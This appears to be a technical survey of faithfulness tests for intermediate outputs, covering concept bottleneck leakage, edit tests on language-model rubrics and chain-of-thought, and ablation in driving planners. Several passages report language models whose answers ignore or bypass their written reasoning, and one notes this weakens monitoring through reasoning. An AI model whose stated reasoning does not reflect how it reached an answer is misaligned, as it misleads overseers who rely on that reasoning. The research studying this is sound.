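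For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the independent model's was 0.79, but the joint model's was 0.44. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single neuron was nearly as accurate as ten. The joint models had lower errors than the oracles on every concept, ranging from 0.44 to 0.50 compared with 0.59 to 0.80. The independent models also had lower errors than the oracles on six concepts, by at most 0.05, perhaps because a predicted concept is a continuous number and the true one is a coarse grade.

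Margeloiu and colleagues also produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both independent and joint models. This is weaker evidence, because they suspected that saliency methods might not suit these models. The bird data also make this result likely, because Koh and colleagues had used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. A model can therefore predict wing pattern very well by recognising the species from the whole bird.

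*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used a more extreme case. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the dataset contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the true concepts could not help predict the label. If the scores still predict it, they must contain other information from the image.

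### Correcting the concepts by hand

The oldest test is to replace predicted concepts with true ones and check whether the predicted label becomes more accurate. Koh and colleagues proposed this as a way for a radiologist to work with the model, but it also tests whether the label depends on the concepts in the expected way. On x-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label predictor had trained on true concepts. But in a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

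A correction can do harm even when the concept was already right, as the two birds show. The label predictor for birds takes unbounded scores, with no exact value for "present", so Koh and colleagues marked a concept as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its values in training. If a bird of the first species scored 0.91 for "spotted wing" and the correction raises its score to 0.97, the label predictor will switch to the second species.

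Feeding probabilities to the label predictor made corrections work better, but raised the joint model's error on birds from 19.9% to 22.4%.

A bad result in this test does not always indicate leakage. When Koh and colleagues replaced the label predictor with a simpler, linear one on x-rays, corrections helped less, even in independent models whose concept scores had not changed. They could not explain why. As with other edit tests, a good result does not rule out leakage either.

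### Rounding the scores

Another test is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. The two birds then both score 1, and any accuracy that came from the gap between 0.91 and 0.97 disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this test on artificial datasets whose concepts had no bearing on the label. The models were highly accurate with the raw scores, but rounding reduced their accuracy to near 0.5, as expected when the concepts are irrelevant to the label.

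Rounding also removes legitimate information. If a wing is half hidden, a score of 0.55 lets the label predictor avoid relying on it, but rounding turns that score into a confident "present". The 2022 study included datasets with ambiguous concepts for this reason, and its models did better on those datasets when they kept track of uncertainty. On real data, accuracy could drop after rounding because leaked information was removed, because information about uncertainty was removed, or both.

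Rounded concepts can still leak information, because a model's errors can carry it. Suppose the model marks "spotted wing" as present for one of our two species and absent for the other. The rounded score now separates them, and the error barely affects average concept accuracy because it involves only one of 112 concepts for one of 200 species. A few concepts are enough for such a code, since eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, more than enough to give every species its own.

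Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about simple images such as handwritten digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for concepts in general. If a linear rule can separate the classes in a network's image features, random concepts will very probably preserve that separation once their number is proportional to the number of features. A wide concept layer can therefore support an accurate label predictor even if its concepts mean nothing.

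*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by contrast, says that hard concepts cannot leak by definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because that paper uses "hard" for models with rounded concepts *and* independent training. The label predictor in such a model learns only from true concepts. The mistakes in the predicted concepts may still differ between species, but the label predictor has not learned to use any information in them. Rounding the scores of a jointly trained model does not offer this protection.

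### Measuring what remains

A more direct approach is to ask how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, from 2025, defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label y. In the example of the two birds, the true concepts c leave two equally likely species, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the scores ĉ settle the question, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is one bit.

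One can estimate the leakage by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also uses the scores. Each classifier's average negative log probability for the right label estimates the corresponding entropy term, and the leakage is the first estimate minus the second. If the first estimate is 1 bit and the second classifier always gives the right species a probability of 0.9, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the estimated leakage is 0.85 bits.

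Nobody knows the true leakage in a real model, so the researchers tested the measure on artificial data. They generated true concepts from some of the input features and mixed other features into both the scores and the labels. Assigning more features to the concepts left fewer to leak, so the estimates should have fallen. They did in nearly all configurations, which varied the number of examples, features and concepts and the amount of noise. In a small trial with actual joint models on synthetic data, leakage fell as λ rose.

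These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its values are accurate. The estimates depend heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often produced negative values, even though the true quantity cannot be negative. A classifier can also miss a pattern in the scores that the model's own label predictor has found, and the resulting low estimate is harder to recognize as an error.

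The measured leakage also depends on the choice of c. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had used the same formula with the model's own rounded concepts instead of the true ones. That version counts everything lost in rounding as leakage, including legitimate uncertainty, and misses any information encoded in the errors that remain after rounding.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes two leakage scores. The concepts-task score measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, and the interconcept score makes the same comparison for the information concepts carry about each other. Both were good predictors of how models respond to corrections. But both scores subtract one total amount of information from another, which can hide leakage. If a predicted concept has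 lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount about something else, the difference is zero.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (which represents each concept with a vector instead of a number), and 0.0017 for an energy-based model. These figures come from a single training run, but the energy-based model's score is lowest because of its structure, which predicts the label directly from the image. Anyone measuring leakage should first check that the label depends on the concepts.

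### Why predicting a concept does not create a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept penalty requires each neuron to carry enough information to recover its concept, but does not limit what other information the neuron carries. A neuron could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement, since the image shows whether the wing is spotted.

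They therefore add the reverse requirement, that the neuron's value be predictable from the concept alone. To enforce it, they minimise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that neuron j carries about the image beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this becomes a penalty on the distance between the neuron's value and a fixed target, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The ordinary penalty only pushes a score towards the correct side, whereas this one pulls the scores for all spotted wings towards the same number. Random noise added to each neuron then obscures the small differences that remain.

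They tested the method by leaving some relevant attributes out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strongest version of the remedy.

| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary (%) | Extra information, remedy (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, remedy (%) |
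|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The concepts in the first two rows' datasets describe little of an object's shape, so the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy came mostly from information that their concepts did not name. When the remedy removed that information, accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10 it removed almost none, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images.

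Ordinary models also retained information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which had no bearing on the label. Even the weakest version of the remedy reduced this to zero. Models using the remedy with a weak or medium penalty also gained the most from corrections, while ordinary models sometimes got worse as more concepts were corrected.

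### The case for some leakage

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the named concepts rarely determine the label in practice, because people usually don't know every relevant concept in advance and can't afford to label them all. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, an independent model correctly identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which added 500 neurons with no assigned meaning to the same 22 concepts, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model.

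The hybrid also responded well to corrections, but only after Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for label errors made when every concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, the label predictor had to learn to use true concepts alongside the extra neurons. Several leaky designs that had responded little or not at all to corrections improved with the penalty.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the middle position that leakage about the label can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, provided it is well controlled, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. For example, if the "red" score also carries information about whether a fruit is edible, nobody can tell what "red" itself contributes.

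### Do the conditions for benign leakage make a model faithful?

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. These involve the true concepts C, the image X, the label Y and the residual R, which is the part of the concept layer that carries unnamed information.

*Sufficiency* requires that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). This means the residual R must hold everything in the image X that helps predict the label Y but is missing from the true concepts C.

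A correction changes one part of the layer. *Localisation* requires this part to add as much information about the label, given the rest of the layer, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. For example, the residual must not contain a second copy of "spotted wing", because correcting only the first copy would then have little effect.

For the two birds, a benign model would give both species the same score for "spotted wing" and record the difference between them in a separate neuron. A person could then correct the wing score without erasing the information that distinguishes the species. This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the model fully faithful. When the concepts are incomplete, sufficiency contradicts exclusivity, because it requires the label information in the image to reach the output by a route other than the concepts.

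The conditions don't establish dependence either, because they describe only where information sits in the concept layer, not what the label predictor does with it. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes this and notes that hybrid models can separate the two kinds of information cleanly and still fail to respond to corrections.

As evidence that the specially trained hybrid does use its concepts, he listed the five neurons with the largest weights in the label predictor for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). A hybrid trained without the extra penalty shared only 2.01. This is good evidence that the named concepts matter. But 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and the hybrid's 26-point advantage in accuracy suggests that they do here, so a user can fairly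 say that the prediction depends on both the listed concepts and something else.

### When correcting some concepts makes things worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the two conditions don't even guarantee that corrections help. In its counterexamples, a concept prediction is wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by an amount that shrinks towards zero as p does. Correcting the concept then raises the expected squared error by at least n × p, where n can be any positive number. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, sufficiency is off by only 0.056, yet the correction adds at least 10 to the expected squared error. The harm can grow without limit because squared error has no maximum, unlike the share of wrong answers in a classification task.

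A correction changes the concept but leaves the residual unchanged. A label predictor may have learned that "plain wing" with a certain residual pattern means a particular spotted species, because the concept predictor always misclassifies that species' wing as plain. Correcting the wing to "spotted" then produces a combination that never occurred in training, so the label predictor's output is unpredictable.

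People will also rarely correct every concept. A radiologist might fix the one that looks wrong and leave the rest, which can make the prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose a model adds up two concept grades, and it grades bone spurs as 2 and joint narrowing as 0 when both should be 1. The errors cancel, so the total of 2 is right. Correcting only the bone spurs wrongly lowers the total to 1, and correcting the narrowing as well brings it back to 2. This model uses its concepts exactly as their labels imply, so a harmful partial correction is not by itself evidence of unfaithfulness.

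Verghese and colleagues measured how common such harm is in hybrid models of the bird task. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss (the error measure used in training) by 0.0198 in models without special training, and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. But even with the penalty, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91.2% of the orders.

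Any increase in average loss counts as harm here, and the worst point along the way averaged only 0.0054 above the starting loss, so the 91.2% figure makes the harm seem larger than it was. However, an average over many birds can hide large errors on a few.

Adding a second penalty for any single concept correction that increases the loss reduced the worst point to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, but the concept predictions were slightly less accurate than with neither penalty. Harm was also more common when the chosen concepts left more of the label unexplained. The concepts were corrected in random order, whereas an expert would start with those that look wrong, so the rate of harm in practice could be higher or lower.

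## Editing the intermediate and seeing whether the answer follows

When a radiologist corrects a concept score in a bottleneck model, the final step uses only the concept scores to produce the answer. A language model that has filled in a checklist still has the original input in its context. If someone then edits the checklist so that it conflicts with the input, the new answer shows which one the model followed.

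The edit test has five steps, in which C is the fixed rule that turns the intermediate M into the answer:

1. Give the model the input X and record the M and Y that it produces.
2. Check whether Y = C(M), meaning that the answer is the one the model's own intermediate implies.
3. Edit M to get M\*, leaving X alone.
4. Ask for a new answer, Y\*, given X and M\*.
5. Check whether Y\* = C(M\*).

Somov and colleagues chose their four tasks to fit this procedure:

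| Task | What the model does | Intermediate | Rule C | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grades a chemistry answer | True-or-false rubric | Count the true items | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Fact-checks a claim | Yes-or-no answers to questions about it | Turn the answers into "supported" or "refuted" | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Checks a statement against a table | A query on the table | Run the query | Change a column or operator |
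| CRUXEval | Predicts what a Python function returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Work out the result from those values | Change a value |

They put the edited intermediate at the start of the model's own reply, followed by a cue such as "Final grade (0-8):", so the model only had to add the answer. The models also always chose their most likely next word. Pasting the *unedited* text back would therefore have reproduced the original answer almost every time, so the pasting itself should have had very little effect on the answers.

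Somov and colleagues call this set-up a "front-door" structure, after Pearl's front-door criterion. That criterion lets a researcher estimate the effect of X on Y from observations alone, even if a hidden factor influences both, but it requires the whole effect of X to pass through M. This condition fails here because the model can also take its answer directly from X. The mislabelling doesn't affect the results, because researchers who set M by hand don't need to infer its effect from observations.

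### Two graded answers

One RiceChem question asks why each successive electron is harder to remove from silicon, and why the fifth takes so much more energy than the fourth. For one student, the open model Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items as true and wrote a grade of 7.0. Its marks on all eight items matched the human marks.

The researchers then changed one item, "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy", from true to false. This left six true items in the rubric, and the model wrote 6.0. The model followed the edit, although the edit was wrong and lowered the student's score by a point.

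The other kind of edit corrects a rubric that the model got wrong. For a second student's answer, the model marked four rubric items as true but wrote a grade of 6.0. (The paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6.0, but the printed version has only four true items.) When the researchers replaced it with the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model wrote 2.0, so its grade followed the corrected rubric even though its first grade had not followed its own.

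### The scores

Somov and colleagues compute three scores, each a share of all the examples:

- F_ID is the share where Y = C(M), before any edit.
- F_OOD is the share where Y\* = C(M\*), after the edit.
- F_Strong is the share that passes *both* checks.

ID stands for "in-distribution" and OOD for "out-of-distribution", because an edited intermediate is unlike what the model normally produces. The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of examples where the answer fitted the model's own intermediate but not the edited one. The second student's grade counts only towards F_OOD.

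System B from the imaginary clinic, which never used its checklist, has an F_ID of 0.95 and an F_OOD of 0.05, but its strict score, F_Strong, is 0 because no patient passes both checks. A model that ignores its rubric can still pass both checks if the rubric contains two mistakes that cancel out, because the corrected rubric then implies the same grade.

Averaging the published scores over all 12 models gives:

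| Task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For AVeriTeC, the paper's text reports averages of 0.72 before the edits and 0.49 on the strict score. These match the paper's table only without Qwen3-235B, the largest model.

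A small gap can result from a model failing the task altogether. The smallest gap in the study is 0.00, for Llama-3.2 3B on TabFact, which scored 0.00 on everything and so had no consistent answers to lose. Low scores can also be misleading. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.00 under one of the stronger prompts described below. With only two possible verdicts, guessing would be right about half the time, so the scoring script probably failed to find a verdict in the model's output. Some of the apparent unfaithfulness in this study is likely due to formatting problems.

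### Ignoring the edit or getting the sum wrong

The answer most often failed to follow the edits where a model could find it without the intermediate. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B scored 0.74 before the edits and 0.16 on the strict score, so about four in five of its consistent answers did not stay consistent after the edits. On RiceChem, where the rubric defines the grade, the same model fell only from 0.83 to 0.70. AVeriTeC is closer to CRUXEval, because models can reach a verdict without the checklist. The 11 models tested both ways averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist and 61% when they had to fill one in first, so a model would often have done better by ignoring its checklist.

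The models may instead have tried to apply the rule and made mistakes. To distinguish between the two explanations, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies C for them. The model copies the rubric into a function call as a list of true and false values, and the function's result, rather than a grade the model writes, counts as its answer. In most cases the gap fell below 0.03, although two small models still had larger gaps on RiceChem (0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B).

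Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule rather than from bypass. But they interpret the same drop on CRUXEval as confirming "active bypass rather than computational inability". Results with the tool can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both problems at once. A model that passes its rubric to a function doesn't have to count, and it also can't write a grade taken from the student's answer.

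Difficulty does not explain the gap very convincingly. The gap includes only examples where the model's first answer matched the rule's, and counting six true items is no harder than counting seven. Difficulty could still matter if the model took its first answer from the input and could not apply the rule.

Two easy additions to the test would help show whether a model is ignoring the edit or having trouble applying the rule. The first is to record which wrong answer the model gives. In an example from the paper, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, y is 4 and the function returns 8. The edit changes y to 7, so the result should be 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably ignored the edit, while one that answers 13 has probably miscalculated. The second is to show the model the edited intermediate without the input. If the model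 applies the rule correctly only when the input is absent, the rule's difficulty does not explain the failure.

With the tool, code computes the answer, so the test only checks whether the model copies the edited list. This may well be a good way to build a system, but it doesn't show that the model would have used the list if it had written the answer itself. Average accuracy also fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval and from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, and stayed about the same on RiceChem. It probably fell because a model can write a bad query and still get the verdict right by looking at the table, whereas the tool runs the bad query.

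The size of the improvement is uncertain as well. The tool section gives original AVeriTeC gaps of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the main table has 0.41 and 0.17 for the same models. The text of an appendix also gives AVeriTeC scores that don't match the adjacent table. Parts of the text may describe earlier runs.

### Should a model follow a false edit?

In the function example, the code is still in the prompt, and 3 + 1 is not 7. The instructions tell the model to simulate the function, so a model that answers 8 has followed them, yet the test counts it as unfaithful. The score is better understood as a measure of control, or how reliably a person can change the answer by changing the intermediate. A teacher who overrides a rubric item needs that control, but a low score doesn't show that the model did anything wrong.

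Somov and colleagues tested whether explicit instructions would make the models follow the intermediate. A "detailed" prompt warned that someone might have altered the intermediate and told the model to follow it over the input. A "max detailed" prompt called the intermediate "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They conclude that stronger instructions bring only limited and inconsistent gains, which holds for the two 8-billion-parameter models they highlight. On RiceChem, the strongest prompt raised the strict score of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.27 to 0.17.

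Their full results show more benefit from instructions, at least for larger models on AVeriTeC. The strongest prompt raised the strict score from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. These models could follow an edited checklist much of the time once they were told that it took priority over the evidence. Many of their earlier failures to follow it look like reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt.

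Somov and colleagues found that most models followed false edits more often than corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. If models rejected edits only because the input contradicted them, they should follow corrections more often, since a corrected rubric agrees with the student's answer. But the comparison is not fair, because the researchers made false edits only where the model's intermediate had been right and corrections only where it had been wrong. The corrections therefore fell on examples the model found harder. A fair comparison would make both kinds of edit on the same examples.

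### Training a model to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely. They used pairs of responses to edited intermediates, in which one response followed the edit and the other kept the original answer. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B. The last column, F_Strong divided by F_ID, is the share of originally consistent answers that remained consistent after the edit.

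| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Surviving share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83 → 85 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43 → 31 |
| TabFact | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68 → 79 |
| CRUXEval | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55 → 62 |

The rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem is the paper's best result for this training, but nearly all of it comes from the first check, which tests whether the model's grades fit its own rubrics. They fit much more often after training, but the share of those grades that also passed the edit check stayed about the same. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 while the strict score fell slightly, so the training made the model better at fact-checking but not at following edited checklists. On TabFact and CRUXEval, the response to edits improved modestly. The second model, Llama-3.1 8B, improved most on CRUXEval (0.22 to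 0.34), but that result varied a lot between training runs.

### Editing free reasoning text

Most edit tests have used ordinary reasoning text, where no fixed rule gives the right answer after an edit. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later tests followed. One model rewrote a sentence of a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning to contain a mistake. The 175-billion-parameter model then regenerated the rest of its reasoning and gave an answer.

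In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% but chose 4.67%. The new answer shows that the text had some influence, but the model had no right way to follow the edit because 6% was not among the options.

Lanham and colleagues measured only how often the answer changed after they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, on a scale where 0 means never. Across eight tasks, the scores ranged from 0.07 on easy school science questions to 0.52 on algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model got 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the reasoning much more for algebra. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning anew each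 time, and an unsure model can change its answer even without an inserted mistake. In a separate comparison of answers with and without reasoning, larger models mostly relied on the reasoning less.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Xiong, Qi and colleagues edited the long drafts that six open reasoning models write before their visible answers. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and the global facts section of MMLU. In one test, they inserted a step that misstated the options, for example by shifting every option by one letter. A model passed if it adopted the new lettering and changed its conclusion to match, or if it openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion. Average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU. Phrasing the step as a second thought usually changed the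 pass rate. For the QwQ model on GPQA, it raised the pass rate for shifted letters from 40% to 69%.

A model that spots a false edit and corrects it in writing passes this test but fails the one designed by Somov and colleagues, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

In another test, Xiong and colleagues changed only the conclusion of the draft. QwQ's answers matched the altered conclusion 19.5% of the time on GPQA and 13.4% on MMLU. R1-32B's answers matched it 40.8% and 81.8% of the time, but the rates fell to 29.9% and 49.6% for a version trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This suggests that such training makes models less likely to follow a conclusion that conflicts with their original answer. Xiong and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not always a failure, since the rest of the draft may still support the original answer.

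They also report "draft reliance", the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer whether it answers at once or explains itself first. This score is easy to misinterpret because a model that ignored the draft and always gave its own answer would score 100%. QwQ had the highest draft reliance on GPQA, at 83.8%, and the lowest match with the altered conclusions.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) edited the free-text reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o. He reversed the logic of the first step, let the agent write the remaining steps, and had another model judge whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. He uses the term "Reasoning Theater" for reasoning that can be altered in this way without changing the answer.

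This is weak evidence. The paper mentions a dataset of 500 queries in one place and an audit of 30 reasoning traces in another, and no division of 30 traces into three groups gives both 92% and 96%. Khanzadeh also notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it wrote this down, the text still led to the answer, and Xiong and colleagues would have counted the text as faithful.

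The contrast between facts and mathematics agrees with better-documented results. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one reasoning step in three small models and made them continue from it. The text constrained the answer more on tasks that were hard for the particular model. They point out that this is a problem for monitoring a model through its reasoning, because the text carries little information on easy tasks, and errors on hard tasks spread before a monitor can act.

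The results of Xiong and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since most of their models followed altered conclusions more often on MMLU, which they describe as the simpler task. But the MMLU questions ask for facts, such as a percentage from a 2018 survey in Tunisia. These require little reasoning, yet a model that doesn't know the figure can rely only on the draft. The results of both studies may depend on how difficult the task is for the particular model.

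### When the edit changes how the model works

All of these tests assume that a model treats an edited step as it would have treated the original. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps such as "511 + 30 = 541". They then changed a digit, so that the step began "611 + 30 =", and recorded whether the model wrote 641. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

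The researchers let the model continue writing and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In the rest, it either invented an extra step to get back to the right total or wrote the right total without explanation. A test that checked only the final answer would have classified nearly all of these continuations as cases where the model ignored the reasoning.

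Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detected the error and then drew on other parts of the text. To test this, they recorded the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier word, during ordinary additions and forced those weights onto runs that contained an edit. For one step, this raised the rate at which the model followed the edit from 21.1% to 73.3%. Forcing weights from edited runs gave 14.7%, so the increase did not come merely from fixing the weights.

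The model may therefore use the step in ordinary runs, and may have stopped using it only because the edit made it look wrong. If so, an edit test can make it seem that a model doesn't use a step when it normally does. Kang and colleagues found the effect in one kind of arithmetic, and it was less pronounced in most other steps. It is also most likely where the model can check the edited step itself, as with 3 + 1 = 7. A model can't check an intermediate this way if it contains information the model can't get elsewhere.

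## Removing or replacing the intermediate

An edit test requires rewriting the intermediate so that it implies a different answer. This is easy with a rubric, but much harder when one module passes the next a few thousand unlabelled numbers. In such cases researchers usually use ablation instead. They remove the intermediate or replace it with something uninformative, then measure how much worse the output gets. The result depends heavily on the replacement, whether they retrain the system, and how they score the output.

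### What goes in the intermediate's place

Removing an intermediate means replacing it with something else, because the next stage of a trained network expects a fixed number of values and can't run with an input missing. The usual replacements are zeros, the intermediate's average over many inputs, its value from another input, random noise, and a mask that hides part of it.

Replacing an intermediate with zeros is the easiest option to program, but it can greatly exaggerate the intermediate's importance. Suppose a planner receives the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and sets the vehicle's speed to 12 + 0.05 × gap, in metres per second. In training, the gap was always between 30 and 50 metres. Three test scenes have gaps of 30, 40 and 50 metres.

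| Gap given to the planner | Planned speeds (m/s) | Average change (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 13.5, 14.0, 14.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Average gap (40 m) | 14.0, 14.0, 14.0 | 0.33 |
| Gap from another of the scenes | varies | 0.67 |

Replacing the gap with zero makes it look six times as important as replacing it with the average does. But the planner's speed varies by only 1 m/s over all the gaps it normally receives, so a change of 2 m/s can't reflect normal use. A gap of zero means the bumpers are touching, which never happened in training. This formula still gives a moderate speed for it, whereas a neural network might output anything.

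Replacing an intermediate with zeros can also make it look unimportant. If the intermediate is a list of obstacles, zeros may mean that the road is clear. The replacement then changes nothing on an empty road, even if later modules rely on the list. If there are obstacles, it gives those modules false information rather than just removing the information.

The other replacements also have problems. An average can describe something that never occurs. If half the recorded paths pass a parked lorry on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the lorry. A value from another input is realistic by itself but can contradict the rest of the scene, so part of the measured loss comes from false information. An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap with hidden activations. Noise leaves some information behind unless it is very strong, and a mask over part of an image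 leaves the surroundings, which may be enough to guess the hidden part.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by hiding each input at random during training, so that the planner learns what to do without it. Li, Li and colleagues trained a planner this way before testing the effect of setting its inputs to zero (*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2024).

### What a driving system's planner receives

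Driving systems are useful for studying ablation because they display so much, which may include boxes around vehicles, lane lines, and the likely paths of other cars. In the best-known research systems, the planner doesn't work from any of these.

UniAD, introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2022), joins perception, prediction and planning in one network. It first turns the camera images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a grid over the ground around the car in which every cell holds a vector. Each module then has a set of *queries*, vectors that gather information from the grid. One query might come to represent a particular van, and another a lane divider. Decoders turn the queries into the boxes and lines that people see, but the modules pass each other the queries themselves, which draw on a wider area of the scene than a box does. For example, the motion module takes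 in the vehicle and map-element queries and the whole BEV grid, according to the paper's supplement.

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compares UniAD's design with that of VAD, a 2023 system that draws its map as lines and polygons. It reports that the planners in both systems take query vectors from the perception modules. The displayed boxes are therefore a side output that the planners do not use. UniAD's occupancy map is the one readable intermediate that does affect the path. It predicts which patches of ground other road users will cover, and a final optimisation step moves the planned path away from those patches.

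To measure how much the readable outputs omit, Weng and colleagues built versions of an improved UniAD whose planner had no access to the BEV grid. The planner received a driving command, such as "turn left", and the output of one module, either in readable form or as queries. *Path error* is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

| Planner's input besides the command | Collisions (%) | Path error (m) |
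|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88 | 4.66 |
| Motion module: boxes | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Motion module: queries | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Mapping module: map | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Mapping module: queries | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Occupancy module: map | 1.85 | 3.26 |
| Occupancy module: queries | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The BEV grid and the motion queries together gave 0.13% and 0.53 m, so the motion queries alone did almost as well. The boxes alone doubled the path error. The map queries should describe only the road, yet a planner that used them hit other road users less often than one that received the boxes. They probably carry information unrelated to the map, perhaps about traffic or the car's own motion. This is leakage, as in the concept scores, but on a much larger scale.

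Newer designs also keep a bypass. The planner in *DiffusionDrive* (2025) uses the perception module's queries, the BEV grid and the camera-view features.

### Retraining without a module, or switching it off

Researchers can ablate a module in two ways. They can train a new system without it, which shows whether the module helps produce a good driving system. They can also block the module's output in the finished system, which shows whether that system uses it. Papers often call both an ablation study, although the results can be completely different.

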